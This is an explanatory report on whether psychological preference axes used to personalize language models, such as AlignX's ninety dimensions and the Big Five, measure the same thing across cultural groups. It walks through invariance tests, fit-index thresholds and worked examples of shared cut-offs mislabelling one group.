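# Do psychological preference dimensions mean the same thing across user populations?

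## Preference axes and the tests of whether they carry over between groups

Personalizing a language model means fitting its replies to each user. Without personalization, two people who ask the same question get much the same reply, though one may want a two-line verdict and the other a patient explanation. Developers can personalize a model by storing facts about a user, retrieving earlier conversations or training on the user's own ratings. Other methods give every user a position on a fixed set of named scales from psychological research on personality and motivation. These scales may cover the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), basic needs such as autonomy or safety, or values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each scale is called a preference axis, or preference dimension.

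A person can read and correct a profile made of fixed axes, and a developer can immediately apply what they learn about users with a high need for autonomy to the next user with the same score. The second advantage depends on the score meaning the same thing for a student in Marburg and a farmer in Kenya. Psychologists have mostly studied WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), but chatbots have users far beyond them. Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades when comparing attitudes between countries. They need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same standing on an attribute have the same expected answers, whichever group they belong to.

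A personalization system based on preference axes starts with evidence about the user, such as questionnaire answers, old posts, or a record of which of two replies the user preferred. A scoring rule or a second language model uses this evidence to place the user on every axis, with either a number or a coarse label such as high, neutral or low. AlignX, for example, uses ninety axes. The system then conditions the language model on this profile, making it part of the model's input. The simplest way is to write the profile into the prompt as a sentence ("this user has a high need for autonomy"). Other designs feed the profile to the network as a list of numbers, or train the model on replies that people with that profile chose. The simplest systems apply the same scoring rule and cut-offs to all users.

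### The measurement model

A need for autonomy is a construct, an attribute that cannot be observed directly and that a set of questions or behaviours is meant to measure. If people who agree with one statement about autonomy also tend to agree with the others, factor analysis accounts for the shared variation with a single unobserved variable, called a factor. Whether that factor measures a need for autonomy is a separate question, that of construct validity.

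Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, start from the common factor model. For a single item it is

*x* = *τ* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *x* is the person's answer, say a number from 1 to 5, and *ξ* (xi) is the person's standing on the factor. The loading *λ* (lambda) is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when *ξ* rises by one unit. The intercept *τ* (tau) is the expected answer of someone at *ξ* = 0. The residual *ε* (epsilon) is the effect of everything else on this particular answer, such as an odd wording or a passing mood. It averages zero, and its variance, *θ* (theta), measures how noisy the item is. *x* can also be a measure of behavior, such as the length of a user's messages or the share of times the user picks the blunter of two replies.

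With several groups, *τ*, *λ* and *θ* may take a different value in each. Full measurement invariance is the condition P(*x* | *ξ*, group) = P(*x* | *ξ*), which means that once a person's standing on the attribute is known, knowing their group doesn't help predict their answer. The groups may still differ in how much of the attribute they have. If people in one country really do like blunt replies more than people elsewhere, for example, that difference is not a measurement problem. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress this distinction between comparable scores and equal scores in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*.

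The tests below all depend on having several items. A group's average answer to an item equals *τ* + *λκ*, where *κ* (kappa) is the group's average standing on the factor. If one group averages half a point higher on an item, the cause may be a higher *τ* or a higher *κ*, and we can't tell which from that item alone. Several items let us separate the two, because a difference in *κ* shifts the average answer to every item in proportion to its loading, while a difference in one item's *τ* shifts only that item.

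### Four levels of invariance

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, fits that model to all groups at once, and then adds equality constraints one kind at a time. If a constraint makes the fit noticeably worse, the analyst rejects it, and the constraints already accepted determine the groups' level of measurement invariance.

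The first test, configural invariance, requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group, while loadings, intercepts and residual variances remain free. Leitgöb and colleagues look for an acceptable fit in each group and standardized loadings above roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Zhou, Lemmer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Measurement Invariance of Scales Assessing Stigma*, gave three questionnaires to 413 Chinese and 416 German students. One of them, a ten-item scale of the shame people attach to their own need for therapy, did not have the same factor structure in both groups. An earlier study had found the same scale invariant across samples from six places, including the United States and Taiwan, so a scale that passes in one set of countries may still fail in another.

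Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal across groups (*λ*₁ = *λ*₂ and so on). A one-unit difference on the factor then has the same size in every group, so researchers can compare how strongly the factor is related to other variables, such as age. They cannot compare averages, because the groups can still differ in where the scale starts.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. The scale then has the same unit and zero point in both groups, so a difference between their averages can be interpreted as a difference in what the scale measures. Many instruments pass the earlier tests but fail this one. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, every scale passed the configural and metric tests between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples but failed the scalar test.

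Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied researchers skip it because comparing factor averages does not depend on it. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness in admissions and employment testing does depend on it. A personalization system is more like an admissions office than a survey of national averages, because it acts on one person's score. Suppose two groups share an intercept of 3.0, a loading of 0.8 and a factor variance of 1, but the residual variance is 0.36 in the first group and 1.36 in the second. The factor then accounts for 64% of the variation in answers in the first group and 32% in the second. The groups' factor averages are still comparable, but the system will mislabel far more people in the second group.

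### How much worse is too much worse?

The oldest criterion is a chi-square test comparing the fit of the model with and without the constraint. In large samples, it flags differences too small to matter, so most researchers rely on fit indices, especially the comparative fit index (CFI). CFI compares the model with a baseline in which the items are uncorrelated, and its best possible value is 1. Researchers usually accept a constraint if CFI falls by no more than .01. The Turkish and English scales passed the metric test, with falls of at most .007, but clearly failed the scalar test, with falls of .023 to .061. A companion rule allows the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), an index of misfit, to rise by up to .015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* applies both rules to a dental questionnaire and notes that there is no consensus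 on the best indices or thresholds.

Researchers disagree about the cut-off, and the choice can decide whether a scale passes. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that violated invariance and found that a permitted fall in CFI of .002 performed well. The common rule permits .01, so a scale whose CFI falls by .006 passes under the common rule and fails under the stricter one. In *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, McNeish reviews evidence that the popular cut-offs do not generalize well beyond the conditions in which they were derived. For example, according to *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, thresholds derived for continuous data often perform poorly on five-point answers.

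Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers often fail to test the configural model properly, and that every later step measures how much the fit worsens from that model. If the configural model fits badly, a small further drop in fit is weak evidence of invariance. The choice of criterion may also affect the result. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, surveyed published tests and found that those reporting alternative fit indices tended to reach higher levels of invariance. This may only reflect the oversensitivity of chi-square, but it is a reason to check the threshold and sample size before accepting a claim that scalar invariance held.

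### When only some items match

Full invariance across many countries is rare, and researchers have developed several ways to work without it. The most common is partial invariance, in which the analyst keeps the equality constraints on the items that satisfy them and frees the others. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of tests. By convention, two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to anchor a factor, but the evidence for this is mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found two items insufficient and a more detailed 2019 simulation that found them sufficient under various conditions.

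Partial invariance has two limitations. First, a factor has no natural unit, so the analyst usually sets one by fixing the loading of a chosen reference item at 1 in every group. If that item is biased, the error spreads to the estimates for all the others. The second limitation matters more for personalization. Factor averages can still be compared when a statistical model estimates them and lets the biased items' parameters differ between groups, but a system that simply adds up a user's answers leaves the bias in the total.

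Approximate invariance allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, the analyst assumes that these differences average zero and have a small variance, such as 0.01. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, ran both kinds of test on the same answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, from samples of 201 to 547 people in eight countries. The exact test supported scalar invariance for 10 of 19 values, and the approximate test supported it for all 19. Because the data were the same, the whole gain comes from allowing small differences, which is defended on the grounds that differences of this size had done little harm in simulations. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that although the method works when there are many small differences that cancel out, a large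 or systematic difference is partly hidden because the assumption pulls the deviant group's estimate towards the average.

A related technique, alignment, lets all loadings and intercepts vary between groups, then chooses the group means and variances that leave the fewest of them different. As a rule of thumb, it is safe to use when fewer than about 20% of the parameters differ. Sometimes invariance holds within clusters of countries but not between them. A developer who found that pattern could use a separate scoring rule for each cluster, but scores from different clusters would then not be on a common scale.

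Item response theory, a neighbouring tradition that grew up around educational tests, treats the same problem under the name of differential item functioning (DIF). It replaces the straight line from *ξ* to the answer with a curve. For a yes-or-no item a common form is

P(yes | *ξ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*ξ* − *b*)))

where *a*, the discrimination, does the work of the loading and *b*, the difficulty, that of the intercept (a higher *b* makes a yes less likely). An item has DIF if people with the same *ξ* have different chances of saying yes because of their group. When only *b* differs, the DIF is uniform: one group is more inclined to say yes at every level of the attribute. When *a* differs, it is non-uniform, and the gap can change direction, so that one group says yes more often at the high end and less often at the low end. A test for uniform DIF regresses each item on group membership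 while holding the factor constant; any effect of the group that remains is DIF. This version suits personalization data rather well, since a choice between two replies is a yes-or-no item.

Older cross-cultural studies often report something simpler, the congruence coefficient. With loadings *a*₁, *a*₂, … in one group and *b*₁, *b*₂, … in the other, it is

*φ* = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² · Σ*bᵢ*²)

Researchers commonly treat a congruence coefficient of about .90 or .95 and above as a sign that two groups share the same factor. But the coefficient can be high even when the loadings differ substantially. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one group and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other give a perfect 1 because they are proportional, although every loading is half as large in the second group. If the second group's loadings are instead 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses the items' order of importance, the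 coefficient is still .86. The calculation also leaves out intercepts. A high congruence coefficient therefore supports something like configural invariance but cannot establish metric or scalar invariance.

### One cut-off, two groups

For example, suppose two groups of users, A and B, rate the statement "I want a direct answer", and the system labels everyone who scores above 3.5 as "wants direct answers". The underlying preference is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The loading is 0.8 and the residual variance is 0.36 in both, so answers have a variance of 0.8² + 0.36 = 1 (treating them as continuous). Only the intercepts differ, at 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B, perhaps because the translated statement sounds more polite in B's language and is easier to endorse.

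In group A, the cut-off is half a standard deviation above the average answer, and about 31% of users get the label. In group B, it is exactly at the average, and 50% get the label, even though both groups want the same thing to the same degree. The gap is larger for a user with an average preference, who has about a 20% chance of getting the label in A and a 50% chance in B. A developer who knew the intercepts could correct this by moving B's cut-off to 4.0. Without a test of invariance, the developer cannot know them and would naturally conclude that people in B are more direct.

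Unequal loadings cause a different problem. Suppose both intercepts are 3.0, but the loading is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. A user whose wish for directness is two units above the mean then has an expected answer of 4.6 in A but 3.4 in B, just under the cut-off. A gap of 0.8 points between expected answers corresponds to one unit of preference in A and four in B. Moving the cut-off does not correct this. Rescaling the answers can equalize the loadings, but the item would still hardly measure the preference in B, where the preference accounts for only 10% of the variation in answers, compared with 64% in A.

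The practical effect of such differences depends on whether they add up across items or cancel out. Lai and colleagues calculated this effect for a test that selects people from two groups using one cut-off on the sum of several items. In one hypothetical case, three of four intercepts differed, but in opposite directions, and the share of truly high scorers identified in the disadvantaged group fell only from 63.8% to 62.7%. When two loadings were also weaker and one intercept was further off, it fell to 52.9%. They then used published estimates for a depression questionnaire from 4,903 Chinese and 1,903 Dutch elderly people. One of its four items about positive feelings, "good", had an intercept of 1.54 in the Chinese sample and 0.68 in the Dutch. With one cut-off for both groups, the difference in that item reduced the share of Dutch respondents truly lacking positive feelings whom the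 test identified to 45.6%, from 60.9% if the items had been invariant. Lai and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a verdict on the questionnaire.

### What each level permits

The levels correspond to things a developer might want to do with an axis.

| Level reached | Equal across groups | What a personalizer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Use the axis at all, scoring each group by its own parameters |
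| Metric | Also the loadings | Carry over the effect of a one-unit difference |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Apply one cut-off to everyone |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Treat scores as equally noisy in every group |

Metric invariance, in the second row, makes a unit of "need for autonomy" the same size in two countries, but people in those countries may still act on it differently. One more unit may go with a wish for fewer instructions in one country and have no bearing on instructions in the other. With metric invariance, a developer can at least check for this, because the two effects are expressed in the same units. Even strict invariance, in the last row, does not guarantee equal accuracy. Lai and colleagues show that a single cut-off still identifies different shares of the people it is meant to find if the groups differ in their true distribution.

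A system with universal labels relies on scalar invariance (the third row), which personality instruments seldom achieve. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found no personality instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They advise against using existing measures to infer differences in average personality between cultures. Some researchers who work with the World Values Survey dispute that comparisons need exact invariance. But their argument concerns country averages, whereas a personalization system has to place individuals.

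### Translation, response style and different constructs

A failed test suggests that a loading or intercept differs between groups, but it doesn't show why. Researchers need to distinguish three causes because they call for different remedies.

The mildest problem is translation, or wording more broadly. "Talkative" marks extraversion in English, but Sheppard and colleagues note that its literal equivalents in Portuguese, Samoan and German can have a negative sense that the English word lacks. When they do, equally extraverted people will agree with the item less readily. Such faults usually affect single items, so one parameter differs between groups while the rest match, and a better translation may fix the problem. Finding the cause generally requires asking respondents. In a study that Leitgöb and colleagues describe, an item on pride in the country's social security system behaved differently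 across five countries. Follow-up questions showed that many Mexican respondents had taken it to be about public safety and wrote about violence. They didn't realize they had misread the question, and a back-translation into English would probably not have caught the error.

Response style is harder to detect, because it can affect all items at once. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, so that the same person endorses both "I like blunt replies" and "I like replies that come to the point gently". Suppose every item on an axis has the same direction and a loading of 0.8, and people in one group add 0.4 points to every answer out of politeness. The result is indistinguishable from a group whose true standing is half a unit higher (0.4 / 0.8), and the scale will pass the scalar test with an excellent fit. Reversing half the items helps separate the two, because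 a true difference raises scores on one half and lowers them on the other, while acquiescence raises both. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites an estimate that response bias makes up 9 to 16% of the variance in human answers, against 81 to 90% in those of language models. The human figure is modest, but it is an overall estimate and doesn't show how much response style differs between groups, which is what distorts comparisons. Leitgöb and colleagues also report experiments in which the same items failed metric and scalar tests merely because some respondents had five answer options and others seven or eleven. Behavioural data don't obviously avoid the problem of response style, since a habit of pressing the thumbs-up button on every reply would distort a profile in the same way.

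The most serious case is a construct that itself differs between groups or is absent from one of them. This usually shows up as configural failure, though that can also mean that the same construct needs different items. Researchers in China who started from local descriptions of personality, as well as translated Western scales, found a factor they called interpersonal relatedness. It covers saving face, maintaining harmony and returning favours, and has no counterpart among the Big Five. Rewording agreeableness items would not capture it, and invariance tests would not have revealed it, because they apply only to the items someone chose to include. A set of axes could reach scalar invariance between American and Chinese users and still omit concern about losing face, which may determine whether a user welcomes a blunt correction from a chatbot.

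## AlignX: ninety preference dimensions for every user

AlignX is a dataset of more than 1.3 million examples for training language models to adapt their answers to each user. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built it mainly from Reddit comments and used it to train a model called AlignXpert. They describe every user with the same ninety preference axes, 38 of which come from theories of personality and needs. They suggest that such systems could serve people of different cultures and education levels better than models that treat all users alike. That would require the axes to mean the same thing for all of those people, which Li and colleagues did not test. However, they describe the system in enough detail to show where it depends on this assumption.

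### Where the axes come from

Five of the axes are the Big Five traits. Another 16 come from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to belonging, esteem and knowledge. Seventeen more, including autonomy, deference, nurturance and play, come from the longer list of needs that Henry Murray published in 1938. Seven are criteria from AI alignment research, such as honesty and harmlessness, and 43 are interest tags from content-sharing platforms, such as pets, gaming and weddings. The last two are age group and gender. A user is positive, negative or neutral on each axis, which allows 3⁹⁰ profiles.

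Li and colleagues took the names of the axes from these theories but did not use the questionnaires. Psychologists usually measure a need such as autonomy with several statements, whereas AlignX has a single question per axis, which a language model answers about a piece of text. Some of the Maslow axes are also only loosely related to Maslow's needs. "Sleep preference", for example, has the values "likes" and "dislikes", and "investment preference" is either aggressive or conservative. Even if a questionnaire on Murray's needs worked equally well in every country, that would be only weak evidence that these axes do.

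### How AlignX turns comments into users

The raw data consists of Reddit posts, each with comments from several people. For each dimension, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, classifies each comment as suggesting a high level, a low level, or neither clearly enough to tell. Its instructions include the example of a toilet joke in reply to a post about a hospital visit, labeled as low neuroticism and high extraversion. Most Reddit readers may interpret the joke that way, but the label relies on a convention about what joking in front of strangers reveals, and such conventions may well differ between cultures.

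An algorithm then sorts the comments into three clusters by their labels, picks two clusters at random and draws one comment from each. It treats one comment as the reply a user preferred and the other as the reply the user rejected, although no Reddit user chose between them. The user's direction on an axis is positive if the preferred comment has the higher level on that axis, negative if it has the lower level, and neutral if the levels are equal.

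Next, the algorithm assembles a user who might have made that choice. It searches the Reddit data for comments on other posts whose labels resemble those of the preferred comment, and keeps 16 whose labels point in the same direction on at least one axis. It collects 16 pairs of preferred and rejected comments in a similar way. Finally, Qwen compares the two original comments and describes a person who would prefer the first. In the example that Li and colleagues give Qwen, the preferred comment complains that young people are trying to find decent jobs and move out of their parents' homes, and the description is of an ambitious tech startup founder.

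Li and colleagues discarded usernames to protect privacy, so the 16 comments may come from 16 different people. A "user" in AlignX is therefore a collection of comments that one language model labelled alike. A blunt comment may be rude in its author's country, while an equally blunt comment from another country is ordinary friendliness. The algorithm can put both into the same profile as evidence of low agreeableness.

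### From a profile to a reply

Li and colleagues trained two versions of AlignXpert from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first uses in-context alignment, which places the comments, pairs and description in the prompt. The second uses preference-bridged alignment, which uses the axes explicitly. Qwen labels each piece of evidence positive, neutral or negative, and the system scores these labels as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them for each axis. Users count as positive on an axis if their average is above an upper threshold and negative if it is below a lower one, and both thresholds are the same for everyone. A fixed rule then turns the profile into phrases such as "Low Agreeableness" and "Strong need for Autonomy", skips the neutral axes, and puts the phrases before the user's question.

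Both versions learn by direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred reply *y*₁ more probable relative to the rejected reply *y*₂. For each example, it computes

*m* = log [π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)] − log [π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. Training increases *m*. Li and colleagues also use *m* to measure accuracy. They count an example as correct if *m* is above zero, which means that the model favours the preferred reply more strongly than the reference model does.

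Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, several of whom also worked on AlignX, give a general formula for systems with explicit axes. A user's overall judgment of a reply is

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the user's position on axis *i*, from −1 to 1, and *r*ᵢ is the reply's rating on that axis. The ratings are the same for all users. This adds a second place where groups can differ. Even if a system measures two users' need for autonomy perfectly, a reply that leaves the decision to the user may seem respectful to one and unhelpful to the other, yet it has only one rating.

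Guan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can also depend on the situation, since a user may want professional replies to technical questions and empathetic ones in casual conversation. Most studies still assume that preferences stay constant, and Li and colleagues do so explicitly. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence against that assumption. It presents AlignXada, which refines a general preference profile to suit the task. The refined profiles kept only 22.8% of the original text but improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model, with an average gain of 3.82 points across all 39. The best way to represent a user's preferences depended on both the task and the model.

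### How accurate it is

Across four benchmarks, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over general-purpose models that had the same user information in their prompts. On AlignX's own test set of 3,716 examples, the general-purpose models scored between 47% and 51%, about as well as guessing. In-context alignment reached 75.19% and preference-bridged alignment 71.10%. When they replaced the inferred directions with the dataset's own, preference-bridged alignment rose to 91.36%. They conclude that the main difficulty is inferring users' preferences, and that the model is already good at acting on them.

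Most of the inference step's errors are preferences inferred where the dataset has none. Only 35.73% of the positive directions it inferred matched the dataset, and 41.60% of the negative ones did.

The 91.36% clearly shows that AlignXpert can follow a description of what someone wants, but it is weak evidence that the model can work out what a real person wants. The dataset's directions come from comparing the same two replies the model has to choose between, so they describe how the right answer differs from the wrong one. Qwen's written descriptions come from the same comparison, and in-context alignment reached 91.44% with these alone. With only the comments or only the pairs as evidence, neither version reached 60%.

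The benchmark closest to that problem is PRISM, a collection of real users' choices between chatbot replies, where the evidence about each user is that user's other choices. On its 868 examples, preference-bridged alignment scored 55.86%, below both in-context alignment (68.17%) and a prompted Mistral-7B model with no such training (66.86%). The explicit axes seem to have reduced accuracy here. Preference-bridged alignment did better on P-SOUPS, a benchmark of preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, where it scored 81.69% and in-context alignment scored 63.33%. Li and colleagues found that most choices in PRISM reflected widely shared wishes, such as for friendlier replies, so PRISM may offer less scope for personalization.

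Li and colleagues also asked four people to compare replies. These judges chose the reply from preference-bridged alignment in 50.00% of cases and the original Llama model's reply in 40.20%, and called the rest ties. But the judges were guessing what the user in a profile would like, so a misreading they shared with Qwen would have counted in AlignXpert's favour. The paper gives no results by country, language or education for any of these tests.

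### What the audits can detect

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the axes and labels are sound. First, across the 1.3 million examples, all but about 14 of the 4,005 pairs of axes (99.65%) had a correlation below 0.5. They take this to mean that the axes capture largely independent aspects of preference.

Correlations in AlignX are low partly because it rarely assigns a positive or negative direction. The error rates of the inference step imply that roughly 80% of the dataset's directions are neutral. Suppose two axes are each non-neutral in 20% of examples, independently of each other, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Both are then non-neutral in only 4% of examples, and even if they always agree there, their correlation is only 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Two names for the same preference could therefore easily pass the 0.5 test if Qwen tended to detect them in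 different comments.

Pooling users also hides differences between groups. For example, users who want autonomy might tend to want concise replies in one group (a correlation of 0.6) and detailed replies in another (−0.6). If the groups have the same size, averages and spread, the pooled correlation is zero and the axes look unrelated. Even matching correlations wouldn't show that the axes mean the same thing in both groups, because a correlation between two axes doesn't test how either axis relates to the evidence for it.

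The second audit compared Qwen's labels with those of human annotators and GPT-4. On 500 examples, Qwen agreed with the consensus of four annotators 85.07% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90.37% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with Qwen on 84.78% of the directions in a sample of 100 examples. These figures are respectable, but chance agreement could be high. If 80% of the labels in the audit were neutral and the rest were evenly split, annotators labelling at random in those proportions would agree 66% of the time.

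A bigger problem is that all the annotators were reading someone else's comment. Li and colleagues say they have excellent English proficiency, which helps them follow the text but doesn't tell them what the writer meant by it. Someone writing in a second language may keep comments short because long ones take effort. Qwen and all four annotators could then wrongly agree that this person has a concise communication style. In *Bias and Equivalence*, van de Vijver uses the term "method bias" for distortions that come from the form of a test, such as how it is administered. To detect it here, Li and colleagues would have needed information from the writers, such as their own ratings of replies, and a comparison of Qwen's errors across groups.

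In the third audit, Li and colleagues checked for a gender stereotype by counting examples by gender and by need for succorance, the desire for love, help, forgiveness and comfort from others. Each of the four combinations contained between 1,973 and 2,117 examples, so they conclude that the data introduces no bias. Some of this balance is expected because chance decides which of two comments the imaginary user prefers, so positive and negative directions should be about equally common on every axis. The count suggests that Qwen doesn't strongly associate succorance with one gender. However, Qwen also inferred the gender labels, and if women and men differed in succorance, a bias in those labels could cancel the difference and produce the same even counts.

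### Abasement and aggression

The correlation between the abasement and aggression axes stands out at 0.86. AlignX defines the need for abasement as submitting to others, accepting blame and punishment, and sometimes even enjoying pain. It defines the need for aggression as controlling, punishing or harming others by force. Li and colleagues suggest that the two may express a single underlying trait, although one might expect people who want to submit to differ from people who want to punish.

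Such a trait is possible, but the labelling could produce the same correlation without it. Both definitions mention punishment and pain or harm, so Qwen may label any comment about cruelty as high on both needs and any pleasant comment as low on both. The correlation would then reflect the topic of a comment more than its author. Mixing communities could also produce the correlation. If people on some forums freely mock both themselves and others, while people elsewhere do neither, the two needs will correlate in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within every forum.

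Questionnaire research gives some reason to doubt the single trait. In *Murray's system of needs and the Big Five Personality Traits*, Anunciação, Marques and colleagues analysed a Brazilian questionnaire covering 13 needs. It has no abasement scale, but it does measure deference, which Li and colleagues list as similar to abasement. The aggression items fell on a factor that Anunciação and colleagues labelled neuroticism. The deference items that loaded clearly on any factor were spread over agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion instead. This comparison is only suggestive, because deference is a milder need than abasement.

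Li and colleagues could narrow down the cause by calculating the correlation within individual forums and by having people reread comments that Qwen labelled high on both needs. The cause matters for users because the axes become instructions to a model. If Qwen mislabels submission as hostility, a user who habitually apologizes could get a profile that includes a strong need for aggression.

### What each step takes for granted

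Using one list of axes for everyone assumes configural invariance, meaning that the same kinds of comment are evidence of the same preference in every group. Averaging the labels also assumes metric invariance. Each label moves the average by the same amount whoever wrote the comment, so comments must reflect the preference equally strongly in all groups. The shared thresholds assume scalar invariance. People with the same preference must be equally likely to write something that Qwen recognizes as a sign of it, or the thresholds will classify them differently.

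Li and colleagues don't state the thresholds' values, so this example assumes an upper threshold of 0.7. Two groups of users have the same strong need for autonomy. People in group A say outright that they want to decide for themselves, and Qwen labels half of their comments positive and the rest neutral. People in group B express the same wish less directly, and Qwen labels only a quarter of their comments positive. With four comments per user, a user needs at least two positive labels to pass the threshold. About 69% of users in A therefore get the label "strong need for autonomy", compared with 26% in B.

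Collecting more comments per user widens the gap. With 16 comments, the threshold requires seven positive labels, and the shares become 77% in A and 8% in B. The extra comments reduce random error, so the system misses the preference in group B more consistently. A lower threshold for B would help only if the developer knew which users belong to B.

Li and colleagues make a reasonable case for their design on other grounds. They don't force every example to have a direction on every axis, so supervision is sparse and irrelevant axes add less noise. In the example above, most users in group B are therefore labeled neutral, which is a milder error than a wrong direction. But a neutral label can mean either that a user has no preference or that Qwen detected none. If Qwen regularly fails to recognize how a group expresses its preferences, people in that group will get generic replies, and nobody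 will notice unless someone checks the results by group.

Li and colleagues also point out that developers can extend the space, so in principle a developer could add an axis for concern about losing face. To show that the model can learn new axes, they trained it further on humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical), with 6,355 examples. The two versions of AlignXpert then reached 53.55% and 53.73%, compared with 51.82% for a Llama model that had only the new training. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and all three scores are close to chance. The experiment also doesn't test whether axes keep their meaning for new people, which is the problem of invariance. Li and colleagues recognize that most of AlignX comes from Reddit, and they assume that preferences are consistent across platforms even where behaviour differs.

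### Maslow's and Murray's needs across countries

Li and colleagues could argue that the underlying needs are universal, so a well-made axis should work across populations. The best-known evidence on Maslow's needs is a 2011 study by the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener. According to the University of Illinois, they used data from 123 countries in the Gallup World Poll, which covered money, food, shelter, safety, social support and respect, among other things. People could have positive feelings and enjoy life even when their basic needs were unmet, which counts against a strict hierarchy. But the poll measured whether people's needs were met, while AlignX has to represent how strongly someone feels a need. A person whom everyone respects may care a great deal about recognition or hardly at all.

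Paunonen and colleagues (1996) studied Murray's needs more directly in *The Structure of Personality in 6 Cultures*. They gave people in Canada, Finland, Poland, Germany, Russia and Hong Kong two questionnaires, one using statements and one nonverbal, which avoids some translation problems. Both produced similar factors in all six places, and those factors resembled the Big Five. This suggests that the needs correlate with one another in much the same way across these cultures, but it doesn't establish equal intercepts, which shared thresholds require.

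Anunciação and colleagues did test their questionnaire for scalar invariance, using data from 272,845 Brazilians, and it passed. However, they compared men with women within one country. They note that most respondents were young and well educated, and that the results may not generalize to other countries.

The closest parallel to AlignX is a test in which people write freely and researchers infer their needs from the text. In *Improving the Assessment of Implicit Motives Using IRT*, Runge, Lang and colleagues (2018) analysed answers from 369 adults in Cameroon, Germany and Costa Rica. Participants looked at pictures of social scenes and wrote briefly about what a person in each scene was doing and feeling. Their answers were scored for affiliation, achievement and power motives. A picture of two people talking might suggest friendship in one country and a dispute over authority in another,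 so a difference in scores could reflect how people interpreted the picture instead of a difference in their motives.

To separate the two, Runge and colleagues treated each picture as an item and tested it for differential item functioning. They fitted one model in which a picture had the same tendency to evoke each motive in all three countries, and another in which that tendency could vary by country. If the second model fitted better, they flagged the picture. Three of the twelve pictures showed signs of bias. They kept these three but estimated separate values for them in each country, an approach called partial invariance. Their model could detect only uniform bias.

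This result is fairly good news for inferring needs from text, but the pictures had an advantage over Reddit posts because researchers had developed them for these three cultures. *The Measurement of Implicit Motives in Three Cultures*, by Hofer, Chasiotis and colleagues in the same research project, used two pretests and a main study to find unbiased pictures for measuring affiliation and power. Even so, a quarter of the pictures that Runge and colleagues tested showed some bias.

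Runge and colleagues also had reason not to simply count how often a motive appears. In earlier studies, people who had written about a motive became less likely to write about it again during the test, as if they had partly satisfied it. AlignX's averages don't account for any such effect. If it also occurs in forum comments, someone who asserts their independence may then write several agreeable comments and end up with a neutral score.

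A developer could adapt this method to AlignX by asking people in several countries to comment on the same set of posts, having Qwen label the comments, and testing each post for bias. The existing data can't be used for this because different people commented on different posts, and Li and colleagues kept no record of who the commenters were.

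## The Big Five questionnaire in face-to-face and online surveys

A personality questionnaire has some advantages over AlignX's labels. People answer for themselves, and each trait has several questions, so researchers can check whether the answers correlate. Psychologists have run such checks on the Big Five more often than on any other set of traits. One widely used questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), asks people how strongly they agree that they are talkative, do thorough work, get nervous easily and so on. Researchers have used it in 56 countries, but many of their samples consisted of university students.

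### The Tsimane

Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave the Big Five Inventory (BFI) to 632 adults from the Tsimane, a people of about 10,000 who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian lowlands. Respondents averaged 1.2 years of schooling, and only a quarter of Tsimane adults could read. The team translated the Spanish version into Tsimane, had another translator translate it back, and discussed each item until the wording seemed right. The Tsimane language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", so some items became descriptions. For example, "is clever and analytical" became roughly "knows how to see things and can make things turn good". The team dropped "has an active imagination" because they found no phrase that people understood consistently. A Tsimane research assistant read the other 43 items aloud, and people answered on a five-point scale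 illustrated with drawings.

The first check was internal consistency, which psychologists usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. If a trait has *K* items and the average correlation between them is *c*, alpha is roughly

*α* = *Kc* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)

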